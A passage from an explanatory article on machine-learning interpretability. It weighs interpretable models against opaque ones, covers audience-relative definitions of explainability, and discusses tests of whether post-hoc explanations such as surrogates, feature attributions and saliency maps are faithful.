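The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and almost tied for first on readmission. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone could see the asthma term, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

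Reading the model's terms helps only someone who knows enough medicine to recognize the odd ones. The original discovery also came from a separate set of rules learned from similar data, so a hospital could use a readable model to find problems in its data and still deploy an opaque one. But it would not know whether the opaque model had learned other false patterns that did not appear in the readable one, and that uncertainty was the original reason for rejecting the neural networks.

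### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Supporters of interpretable models often cite a comparison by Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her co-authors. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a popular article from the business school, the researchers write that on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, a readable model could replace an opaque one without losing accuracy.

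The study itself reports nearly the opposite. The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%), and readable models did at least as well on the other 28. Most of the differences were small, but a few were very large. The popular claim could be correct only if small losses are treated as no loss.

The study set a strict standard for readability, allowing each readable model at most seven elements, such as rules, coefficients or end points of a decision tree. The comparison also slightly favoured the opaque models, because the researchers chose the best model of each kind by its results on the test data, and there were more opaque candidates.

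Another finding from the study supports Rudin's first argument. The researchers trained small models to imitate the best opaque model, then used the small models to make the predictions. On the datasets where opaque models had performed best, these imitations were more accurate on average than small models trained on the original data. A bank could therefore use a neural network to train a better decision tree, then deploy only the tree.

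Studies from 2025 and 2026 generally find smaller gaps, but they allow larger readable models. Many use explainable boosting machines, a modern type of additive model from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes their accuracy as comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine on health survey data. The machine scored 0.8430, the same as the opaque model XGBoost and slightly below two others, CatBoost (0.8439) and TabICL (0.8440). It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

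In other results, interpretable models perform slightly worse than opaque ones. Selbæk and Hammer report an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, so the opaque model ranked about 17 more of every 1,000 positive-negative pairs correctly. They conclude that an accurate opaque model with post-hoc explanations can keep this advantage and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable. It matched the opaque models on some datasets but was slightly less accurate than XGBoost and random forests on another.

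*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not include opaque models. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best, while plain linear models were near the bottom. There was no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. A developer who insists on a plain linear model for predicting numbers may therefore lose accuracy even compared with other interpretable models.

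All these comparisons use tabular data, in which each column has a meaning, such as age or debt. They also keep the data fixed, so they cannot test Rudin's claim that interpretability often improves accuracy by helping people find errors in the data. Her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. Crook and colleagues reply that this kind of work takes time and expertise, and that a fair comparison would give developers the same resources to study and explain an opaque model.

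Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks currently have an advantage with images, sound and text, but argue that developers can make the networks themselves interpretable. One example is a bird classifier with an extra layer that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The classifier adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the original networks. People can read the final sum, but the earlier layers, which turn pixels into the features being compared, are still those of an ordinary neural network.

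Crook and colleagues doubt that simple models can match neural networks on images and language, because researchers spent decades designing features for such data by hand without reaching adequate performance. Some patterns may be too numerous or too subtle for anyone to write down. It is a further question whether developers can build language models that are interpretable in themselves.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious. It notes that sceptics point to the lack of an objective measure of interpretability, without which nobody can say exactly how much is lost for a given gain in accuracy.

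### "Interpretable" is not a fixed class of models

The main objection to Rudin's view is that it relies on a category with no clear boundary. Besides simulatability, a person's ability to work through the whole model, Lipton distinguishes two other senses in which a model can be transparent:

- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training method, for example because they can prove that it always arrives at a single solution.

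A model can have one of these properties without the others. In a full decision tree of depth 10, every applicant answers ten yes-or-no questions. Each level doubles the number of paths, so the tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points, or leaves, and 1,023 questions. Anyone can follow a single decision in ten steps, and each question may be clear, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and a full tree already has eight leaves at depth 3.

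The accuracy studies set different limits on how large an interpretable tree can be. Goethals and her co-authors allowed up to seven leaves, while Billa and colleagues allowed a depth of 6, which can mean 64 leaves. Billa and colleagues classify small trees as simulatable but explainable boosting machines as decomposable. The pneumonia model is also decomposable, since a doctor can inspect each of its 56 terms but could hardly hold them all in mind. Most of the evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy only slightly therefore comes from decomposable models. Where researchers required models small enough to grasp as a whole, opaque models were more accurate in more of the comparisons, though usually by a little.

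Decomposability also has weaknesses. Lipton points out that a model of flu risk may give flu vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Linear models may also need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as neural networks, and those inputs can be hard to understand. Some developers apply the label "interpretable" very broadly. *xRFM* (2025) calls its model interpretable although it combines a tree with kernel machines, which make predictions by measuring how similar a new case is to the training cases.

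Rudin agrees that interpretability has no single definition, and replies that it depends on the domain. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. For a loan model, the constraint might be a small number of inputs, or a rule that more debt can never improve the score. A limit on inputs would make no sense for photographs, since an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues compare interpretability to accuracy, which researchers also measure differently in different fields. They also distinguish fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones, and generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data.

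A large model can also give short explanations. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. A rejected applicant only needs to see one condition that applies to her. This explanation is completely faithful because it is part of the model. However, fixing that problem doesn't guarantee her a loan, since another condition may also apply. An auditor would still have to examine the whole list.

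Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, agree with Rudin that explanations from a separate model are unsuitable for high-stakes uses. But they argue that transparency is necessary, not sufficient, for understanding. They cite a study in which people had to name the most important input to a decision tree from a diagram of it. People tended to choose the input at the top, which is not always correct. Experiments are needed to determine whether people in general understand transparent models better than opaque ones.

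One proposal is to judge an explanation by its source instead of by when it was produced. A program could search a 1,024-leaf decision tree for the nearest leaf that leads to approval, then tell a rejected applicant what would have to change. The program runs after training, so its explanation is post-hoc in the ordinary sense. But the explanation is true of the tree because it comes directly from the tree's structure, whereas an explanation taken from a surrogate model may not be true of the original model.

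Sokol and Vogt also think that adapting interpretability to the domain is not enough. Constraints that engineers and domain experts choose may make a model clear only to them.

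## The view that explainability is relative to a person

Some authors hold that an AI system is explainable only relative to a person, an aspect of the system and a context, much as a shop is nearby only relative to a place. Many of these authors work in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that settles what a system must do before anyone builds it. A customer who asks only for an "explainable" system gives the developers nothing definite to build or test.

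### Definitions that name the audience

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives the example of a car's navigation system. The system routes the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident in between. An engineer could find this reason in the system's message log, but an average driver could not. A symbol on the map at the accident site might be enough for the driver. The log and the symbol both carry the relevant information, so what counts as an explanation depends on who has to use it.

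Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, developed this idea into a definition with several variables. As Leue and colleagues summarise it, a system is explainable if some means M can produce an explanation of an aspect Y of a matter X for a target group G in a context C. Something counts as an explanation if processing it in C makes any representative member of G understand Y. According to *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements*, Köhl and colleagues also proposed a sentence template for requirements that accounts for audience and context.

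The word "representative" prevents one driver who doesn't know the map symbol from disqualifying an explanation that works for drivers in general. But someone has to decide what a representative loan applicant knows, and a group that includes both accountants and people who struggle with arithmetic may not have a representative member. The bank would then have to treat them as two groups.

The means M can be the system itself, another program or a person, so a manual written by an engineer counts. Bohlender and Köhl add that an explanation must be available in practice, so a true account of the bank's neural network does not help if nobody can produce it.

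Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They define a system as explainable to an addressee, with respect to one aspect of the system and in a given context, exactly when some explainer can give the addressee information that lets them understand that aspect in that context. The aspect can be the model's parameters, the criteria behind a decision, the outcome the system pursues, its accuracy or the information it holds about its user. The context includes time pressure and the stakes. A system can therefore be explainable in one respect and not in another: a bank might be able to explain how accurate its network is but not why it refused a particular applicant. In *Explainable software systems* (2022), the same three authors say that their concept covers software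 in general, not just AI.

Leue and colleagues combined these definitions in 2026 and made three changes. They added the goal of the explanation, written θ. They also separated the system that explains from the system that someone wants to understand, and gave each its own context. In their example, Bob gives up trying to order from a smart coffee machine and later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself. Finally, they require only that an explanation *contributes* to understanding, whereas Köhl and colleagues require that it makes the person understand. A letter with the explanation "your debt counted against you" contributes something, so it meets the newer requirement but probably not the older one.

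The table applies the three definitions to the rejected applicant.

| Element | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues | Leue and colleagues | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | Aspect Y of a matter X | Aspect X of the system S | Matter X in a system S_X | The part her debt played in the refusal |
| Audience | Target group G | Addressee A | Target group G | Rejected applicants without technical training |
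| Source | Means M | Explainer E | System S_E, by means M | Software that writes refusal letters |
| Context | C | C | C_E for the explanation, C_X for the event | Reading at home; the bank's decision last week |
| Goal | Not a separate variable | Not a separate variable | θ | Deciding what to change before reapplying |
| Test | A representative member understands | The addressee can understand | The information contributes to understanding | She knows how repaying debt would affect the result |

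### What the audience brings

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability as the process by which a person gets from information to understanding, which the previous definitions do not describe. The person receives transparent information about a model, which may itself be a black box. They reach understanding by interpreting this information using their background knowledge and reasoning about it in a particular context.

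Transparent information is therefore not enough to make a system explainable. Sokol and Flach cite the vision researcher David Marr, who pointed out that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only their feathers. Anyone can inspect a feather, but its structure makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Likewise, the bank's formula explains the refusal only to people who can interpret its weights.

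People can also understand the same thing at different depths. Someone who knows that a switch turns on the light has a functional understanding, which is enough to use the switch. Someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit, and that the current heats the bulb's filament, has a structural understanding that also applies to other circuits. An applicant who knows that less debt improves her chances has a functional understanding of the loan model, and she may not need more. Sokol and Flach conclude that opaqueness is a matter of degree, rather than a simple division of models into black boxes and others, because even a model that its owner keeps secret may be clear to the people who built it.

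Zhong also separates the person who prepares an explanation from the person who receives it. An analyst interprets the data, the model and its output, then chooses what to pass on to the recipient, who interprets it again with different background knowledge. Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that is *intended* to make an outcome understandable. This condition is weaker than Köhl and colleagues' condition. Even if no applicant understands the bank's letters, the system can still be explainable in Zhong's sense, because the bank meant them to be understandable.

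### Three meanings of "subjective"

Chazette and colleagues describe requirements such as explainability as "subjective, interactive, and relative". The word "subjective" could mean any of three things here:

- **Audience-relative:** the answer differs between audiences, but it is a matter of fact once someone has specified the audience.
- **Felt:** a system is explainable if its users feel that they understand it.
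- **Unmeasurable:** nobody can test whether a system is explainable.

Most writers in this debate hold only that explainability is relative to an audience. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, compare it to height. A person of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, and both statements are objective once the comparison is clear. Similarly, they say, an explanation has no definite quality until someone specifies the audience and the purpose, but it can then be objectively good or bad. Bohlender and Köhl explicitly say that an agent who merely thinks she understands does not meet their definition.

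Nyrup and Robinson discuss a criterion from Besold and Uckelman (2018) that comes closest to the felt sense. It requires a system to satisfy the user's "subjective epistemic longing", meaning that it helps people learn what they want to know. This requires more than a feeling, because users can be wrong about whether they have learned it.

Writers who hold this view still leave some room for measuring explainability. Zhong says that his definitions are not measurement scales, but adds that researchers have to observe whether an explanation was meaningful to its recipient. Nyrup and Robinson deny that explainability is a single property that researchers can measure without reference to an audience. Chazette and colleagues count it as an advantage that their definition makes explainability measurable, because questionnaires and usability tests can show what a person understands. *A Survey on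 Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) instead defines explainability as the potential of information to be used for explaining, as distinct from the act of explaining, so the thing to measure would be a property of the information itself.

The three senses are also logically separate. Suppose the bank gives its formula to two applicants and asks each to predict the decision on ten altered applications. If one gets nine right and the other four, the results differ between people, but they are measurements and do not depend on how either applicant feels. Feelings can be measured too, for example by asking people to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. And some facts about understanding cannot be measured. The parole officials of 1928 either understood Burgess's points or did not, but nobody can test them now.

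### Explanatory pragmatism

Nyrup and Robinson base their account on two ideas from the philosophy of science. The first is that explaining is an act of communication, which gives an audience information so that they gain some relevant understanding. The second is that understanding is the ability to draw inferences. Someone might memorise a computer textbook, but few people would say they understood computers if they could not work out that a computer had stopped because its hard disk broke.

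Together these ideas define explainability as a matter of degree. In a conversational context C, a phenomenon P is explainable by an explainer S to an audience A to the extent that S can give A information that lets A draw the inferences about P that the purposes in C require. Applying this definition involves identifying who the audience is, why they need an explanation, which inferences they must be able to draw, what information they need to draw them, and who will supply it.

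The purposes need not be the audience's own. Nyrup and Robinson imagine Mo, whose fridge has broken. He says that he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, which makes repair the relevant purpose. Jill understands the fridge in that sense if she can repair it, even if she has no interest in doing so. In the loan case, a campaigner might say that applicants should be able to contest refusals. By that standard, the system is poorly explainable to an applicant who cannot contest hers, even if she only wanted to know how much debt to repay. The bank and the campaigner could agree about what the refusal letter achieves and disagree only about what it should achieve. Nyrup and Robinson want such disagreements to be made openly, but their framework does not determine whose purpose should prevail.

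They also list five obstacles to explainability. Secrecy, unfamiliar technical vocabulary and complexity are the familiar ones. The other two, which they call semantic mapping and domain knowledge, can affect even very simple models. Their example is a system that predicts congestion at a road junction from camera images, using one linear rule. The more activity there is in a certain set of pixels, the more likely congestion becomes. They consider three versions:

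- The pixels are scattered across several cameras. The rule is simple, but nobody can connect it to anything they know about traffic.
- The pixels show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction. People can see why the rule works, and can ask whether it will still work if roadworks divert that traffic.
- The pixels show a car park in another part of the city. Everyone can recognise a car park, but nobody knows why it should matter to this junction.

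The rule has the same form in all three versions, and a person could do the calculation equally easily in each. Only the version with the turn-off is much help for judging when the predictions will fail. Nyrup and Robinson note that developers can also simplify the system or train the audience, so more information is not always the remedy.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) develop the communicative approach further in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. Their formal account of causal explanation combines a theory of conversation with the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They report that several widely recognised virtues of explanations follow from it.

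The 2022 definition treats explanation mainly as the transfer of information from one party to another. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revise this in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, describing explanation as interaction. They argue that an explanation's quality depends both on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts. They apply the revised framework to feature attribution, interface design and school lessons about AI. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) take a more radical position in *Emergent, not Immanent*, arguing that explanations emerge between the model, people, tools and context rather than residing in the model. It is harder to see what would make an explanation wrong on their view, whereas the revised pragmatism keeps faithfulness as one of its standards.

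### One plot and two questions

A developer and a regulator can look at the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. *Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, starts from this case. Researchers usually evaluate such plots for faithfulness, sparsity (how few inputs they include) and stability. These properties concern how the plot relates to the model, and they show little about how the plot relates to the question someone wants to answer.

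The applicant's SHAP values of −5 for income, −10 for debt and −5 for late payments may illustrate this view. A developer can use them to check that debt counts for more than income in this case, but a regulator cannot use them to find out whether the bank would have refused a man with the same finances, even if both accept that the values are correct.

*Explanation for Whom?* proposes a property called hospitality as an alternative to making a separate explanation for each audience. A hospitable record contains a separate, labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions. All the answers come from the same decision, and any divergence between them is left visible. This would make it harder for a bank to give applicants a reassuring account and the regulator a different one. Someone would still have to decide which questions are legitimate, which raises the same kind of disagreement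 about purposes that Nyrup and Robinson leave open.

### Evidence and its interpretation

The developer and the regulator had the same numbers in front of them and differed over what the numbers were good for. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, build a general framework on the difference between numbers and what people take them to mean. They divide every explanation into two parts. *Evidence* is objective information from the model, such as its weights. An *interpretation* assigns a meaning to the evidence. If M is the model, x the input and ŷ the output, then

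evidence: e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

explanation: E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

Here ξ is the method that extracts the evidence e, and g is the interpretation of that evidence. An explanation can fail because of g even if e is perfectly accurate. The main example is attention weights. The weights themselves are accurate, but Rizzo and colleagues say later research disproved the common interpretation of each weight as a word's importance to the output.

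A reader could make the same mistake with the bank's formula. Debt lowered this applicant's score by 30 points and late payments lowered it by 10, but a reader might infer that late payments mattered most, because their weight of −5 is the largest and the weight on debt is only −2. The weights are not comparable, because one applies to each late payment and the others to each thousand pounds. If the bank recorded debt in single pounds, the weight on debt would be −0.002 and every decision would stay the same. Rizzo and colleagues accept that a larger weight means a larger contribution only if the developer has first put the inputs on a common scale.

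They also suggest a way to score faithfulness. A model works in steps, and evidence may bear on only some of them. For each step i, let εᵢ be the evidence's explanatory potential, meaning how much of that step it can account for, and let φᵢ be how accurately the interpretation describes the step. One possible score for the whole explanation is

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

One way to measure an attention layer's explanatory potential is by its share of the model's parameters. If the layer holds 10% of the parameters, even a perfect interpretation of it scores only 0.1. This measure is crude, because a small layer can have a large effect on the output. Finding φᵢ for a network whose steps nobody can interpret is a harder problem.

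Rizzo and colleagues reject the category of intrinsically interpretable models. They argue that every model is explainable to a degree that depends on how effective the explanations are for the user. In a linear regression, the weights describe the whole model, so they have the greatest possible explanatory potential, and the usual interpretation of them is faithful if the inputs share a scale. But such a model may be close to a black box for someone without training. They therefore place models on a continuum from harder to easier to explain. Their argument shows that no model is interpretable to everyone, but the difference Rudin cares about remains. The bank can explain its formula exactly by using the formula itself, while an explanation of the neural network needs an interpretation that could be wrong.

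### A convincing account that is false

If explainability depends on what a person understands, understanding has to be more than a feeling. Otherwise, a false but persuasive explanation could make a system explainable. Suppose the bank writes that it refused the applicant because of her debt, but the neural network's decision was actually based on her late payments. The letter is clear and she is satisfied with it, so she pays off her debt, reapplies and is refused again.

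Such falsehoods are easy to produce by accident. Rizzo and colleagues describe a model that distinguishes pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. It might have learned to recognise stripes and gills, or just savannas and rivers, and its answers could be the same in both cases. A user would probably find stripes the more natural explanation. People also tend to explain behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions, and may do so even for a model that has none.

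One reply is that understanding must be correct. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish information, which cannot be false, from its representation, which can be. A faithful explanation carries information about its subject, unlike a made-up story. They suggest testing understanding by its effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading an explanation of it. But they warn that giving her the finished fix would also let her repair the bug without understanding it. Prediction tests have a similar weakness. In the example of the model that flags people with more than three arrests, someone who believed that it flags everyone in group A would predict 80% of its outputs correctly but be entirely wrong about how it works.

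Leue and colleagues' final definition requires "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. They concede that an explanation can lack these properties, but consider explanations based on false information undesirable. They think correctness is achievable because engineers can derive explanations from models of the system, such as its design documents, although they admit that models of the surrounding context are always simplified. Deriving explanations this way works better for a coffee machine than for a neural network, whose design documents do not describe what it has learned. The decision tree that agrees with the bank's network on 93% of applications would not meet the correctness requirement.

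Nyrup and Robinson expect that in most cases an explanation must be true to serve its purpose, so they do not add a general requirement of truth. The applicant wants to get a loan next time, and the false letter is a bad explanation for her because it leads her to the wrong conclusion about how to get one. But they accept that some purposes do not require truth. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the only purpose of explaining this is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness. If the relatives believe in astrology, an astrological explanation would count as a good one in that context.

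They reply that a coherent story is rarely the only purpose, and that giving patients and relatives nothing more is paternalistic and potentially manipulative. They prefer to treat this as an ethical question rather than settle it by definition, partly because some people may think a meaningful narrative matters most at the end of life. This approach is reasonable for comparing different people's claims about explainability, but it is a weakness in a standard that organisations apply to their own systems, because a bank could choose a purpose for which it doesn't matter whether its letters are true.

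Rizzo and colleagues answer the objection by distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation fits the user's own understanding of the model, so it depends on the user and researchers can assess it by studying users. Faithfulness depends on the model, and only a proof or a test against the model can establish it. The bank's formula is faithful, though a layperson may not find it plausible. The false letter is plausible but not faithful. Rizzo and colleagues call faithfulness crucial in medicine, and plausibility important but not indispensable.

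### Adding an audience to the either-route definition

These replies restore the fidelity requirement from the either-route definition. The US standards institute NIST also treats fidelity and understanding as separate requirements. *The Right to Explanation in AI* reports that one of NIST's four principles is that the intended recipient understands the explanation, and another is that the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its conclusion. The other two call for giving reasons and stating the limits of the system's knowledge.

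For most purposes, the audience-relative view can be stated by adding an audience to each route. A system is explainable to an audience, on a given question, if the audience can follow the task model well enough to answer the question, or if someone can give them an explanation that they understand and that is faithful on that question. The first route now requires the model to be interpretable to a particular audience, which meets the complaint from Rizzo and colleagues about models that only practitioners can read. The second route still requires a faithful explanation for every audience. Leue and colleagues' stricter version fits this definition well, but the astrology example does not, because it doesn't require the explanation to be faithful.

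Even with the addition, the either-route definition covers only how a model reaches its outputs. For Chazette and colleagues, the aspect X can also be the system's accuracy or aims, which a person may understand without knowing anything about the calculations.

This also explains why Nyrup and Robinson find a simple model highly explainable to researchers but not fully explainable to some doctors. The model is linear, has nine inputs, and predicts whether patients will recover consciousness after a brain injury. The doctors must decide whether to use it in a new hospital. They may follow every step of the calculation, but they lack knowledge of the brain processes behind it, which might work differently in other patients. Here X is the model's reliability in a new place rather than its calculation, and a doctor cannot judge that reliability from the model alone, however simple it is.

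## Whether an explanation of an opaque model can be faithful

Markus and colleagues accept an opaque model if it comes with a faithful explanation, while Rudin holds that no such explanation can be completely faithful. The dispute depends partly on what an explanation has to match. A surrogate model can give the same answers as the task model for different reasons, using different inputs or steps to reach them.

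### The same answers for different reasons

Suppose the bank's opaque model approves anyone with an income of at least 30,000 and ignores everything else, but nobody at the bank knows this. An analyst fits a surrogate that approves everyone with a northern postcode and refuses everyone with a southern one. She compares the surrogate with the model on 100 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Opaque model | Surrogate |
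|---|---|---|---|
| North, income 30,000 or more | 48 | Approve | Approve |
| North, lower income | 2 | Refuse | Approve |
| South, income 30,000 or more | 3 | Approve | Refuse |
| South, lower income | 47 | Refuse | Refuse |

The two models agree on 48 + 47 = 95 applicants, but the surrogate gives the wrong reason in every case. The analyst can discover this by flipping every postcode while holding income fixed. The surrogate then changes all 100 of its answers and the opaque model changes none, so they agree on only five applicants.

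If income and postcode are related in the same way among the next 10,000 applicants, the two models will again agree on about 95% of them, so testing more applicants in the ordinary way would not reveal the problem. The five disagreements are a clue, because in each the opaque model's answer fits the applicant's income. But if every high earner lived in the north and every low earner in the south, the models would agree on everyone, and only an invented or specially chosen applicant could show the difference between them.

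Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a case in which researchers tested an explanation by altering the input. DeGrave and colleagues had trained neural networks to detect a viral infection on chest X-rays. Maps of the image regions that mattered most included the markers that label left and right. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped predict the label. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps correctly identified something the networks relied on, which is evidence that a post-hoc explanation can be faithful on a specific point.

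Changing a model's inputs shows which ones affect the output, but not how the model calculates it. One program might compare each income with 30,000, while another looks it up in a long list of approved incomes, and both could give the same answer for every possible applicant. An engineer who has to repair the program needs to know which method it uses, though an applicant does not. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on how much it claims about the model's workings.

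### Removing inputs

A feature attribution is a list of scores, so researchers can't check it against the model's answers as the analyst checked the surrogate. Instead, they often remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions of this test. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the prediction when the top inputs are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only the top inputs remain. If the scores are faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

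A model usually needs a value for every input, so "removing" an input means replacing its value with another. The bank's three-input score shows how much the choice of replacement matters. The applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and two late payments, which give her a score of 0. The table shows how setting one input at a time to zero or to the average applicant's value changes her score.

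| Input replaced | Change with zero | Change with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | +5 |
| Debt | +30 | +10 |
| Late payments | +10 | +5 |

Income matters most if the replacement value is zero, but debt matters most if it is the average. An explanation that ranks income first would do well on the test that uses zero and badly on the test that uses the average, even though the model is the same and anyone can read it.

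Researchers have found the same problem with images, where they replace pixels with a baseline such as black or grey. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that in earlier work the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the baseline. Replacing pixels can also create images unlike any in the training data, and a model may react to that difference rather than to the missing information. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, add that the results depend on how researchers divide the image into regions and in what order they remove them. Akter et al. treat these tests as complementary evidence, not definitive measures.

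One remedy is to retrain the model without the removed inputs, so that incomplete data resembles the data it was trained on. But the retrained model is a different model and may rely on other inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, also point out that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model.

Removal tests can miss an input that the model uses. In the two-input example, removing only one of the applicant's two problems does not change the OR model's output. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. SHAP values add up by construction, so SHAP passes this test whether or not a reader can learn anything from the scores.

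### Randomising the model

Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps, and a map that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing whatever the model did. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each stage. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change.

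The maps changed for plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and for GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

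In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They argue that if an explanation of CT scans stays the same after someone randomises the diagnoses, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

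Integrated Gradients multiplies averaged gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. Because the image is part of the calculation, the bird's outline remained visible after much of the network had been randomized. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the label, soon had no relation to the original ones. Someone who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

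A method that fails these tests is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, but passing them proves little. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because different weights would give different noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that random weights made one measure of explanation error worse, but that the effect depended on how those weights were chosen.

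### Planting a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of most opaque models, so removal and randomisation tests do not compare an explanation with a correct one. Researchers can get closer to such a comparison by building a dataset in which they know which parts of the input are informative.

*Feature salience* (2026) tested whether attributions track informative features, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first version of the data, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark, so a model that used only the watermark would be right 80% of the time. In the second, the watermark was equally common on both animals and carried no information about the label. In the third, it appeared only in the test images. If attributions track what is informative, the watermark should score highly only in the first version. The study concludes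 that attributions are driven by how visually prominent a feature is, not by how informative it is.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses attributions to find out what a model has learned about its task. It is weaker evidence that the attributions are unfaithful, because a trained model may not behave as the researchers intended. For example, a network might respond to an uninformative watermark in order to cancel its effect on the pixels underneath. An attribution that highlights the watermark would then be correct.

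*ShapBPT* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by replacing the trained network with an artificial model. The model's output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct explanation is known exactly. *ShapBPT* acknowledges that such a model is less realistic than a neural network. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead derives the correct scores by intervening on the inputs, much as the analyst flipped postcodes.

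Testing an explanation method on an artificial model with a planted answer can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still fail on the bank's network. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods under controlled conditions on tabular data and found that none was best in every case. It warns that choosing a method by reputation risks plausible but inaccurate explanations.

### Methods that contradict one another

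Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. They then compared six attribution methods, which make 15 pairs, on three kinds of data:

- **Defendants.** A neural network used seven facts about each person to predict whether COMPAS rated them high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the rank correlation was negative in multiple cases. Rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.
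- **News articles.** A network sorted articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were in the same position on both lists.
- **Photographs.** LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The measure for news articles is strict, because two lists with the same words in a different order can score zero. When Krishna and colleagues ignored the order, the overlap between two of the gradient methods was 61%.

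The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. On the bank's formula, the gradient for each input is its weight, so late payments rank first with −5. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the points that input adds to the score, and income ranks first with 40. SHAP values rank debt first with −10. All three rankings are correct, even though they differ on a model that anyone can read. Krishna and colleagues also found disagreement on logistic regression, although it was often stronger on the neural network.

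In practice, users rarely know which question a method answers. Of the 14 survey participants who had met conflicting explanations in their own work, seven relied on personal rules such as a favourite algorithm, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring fidelity. In an exercise with conflicting explanations, participants often chose one because it fitted their intuition better, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

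### When a local explanation is informative

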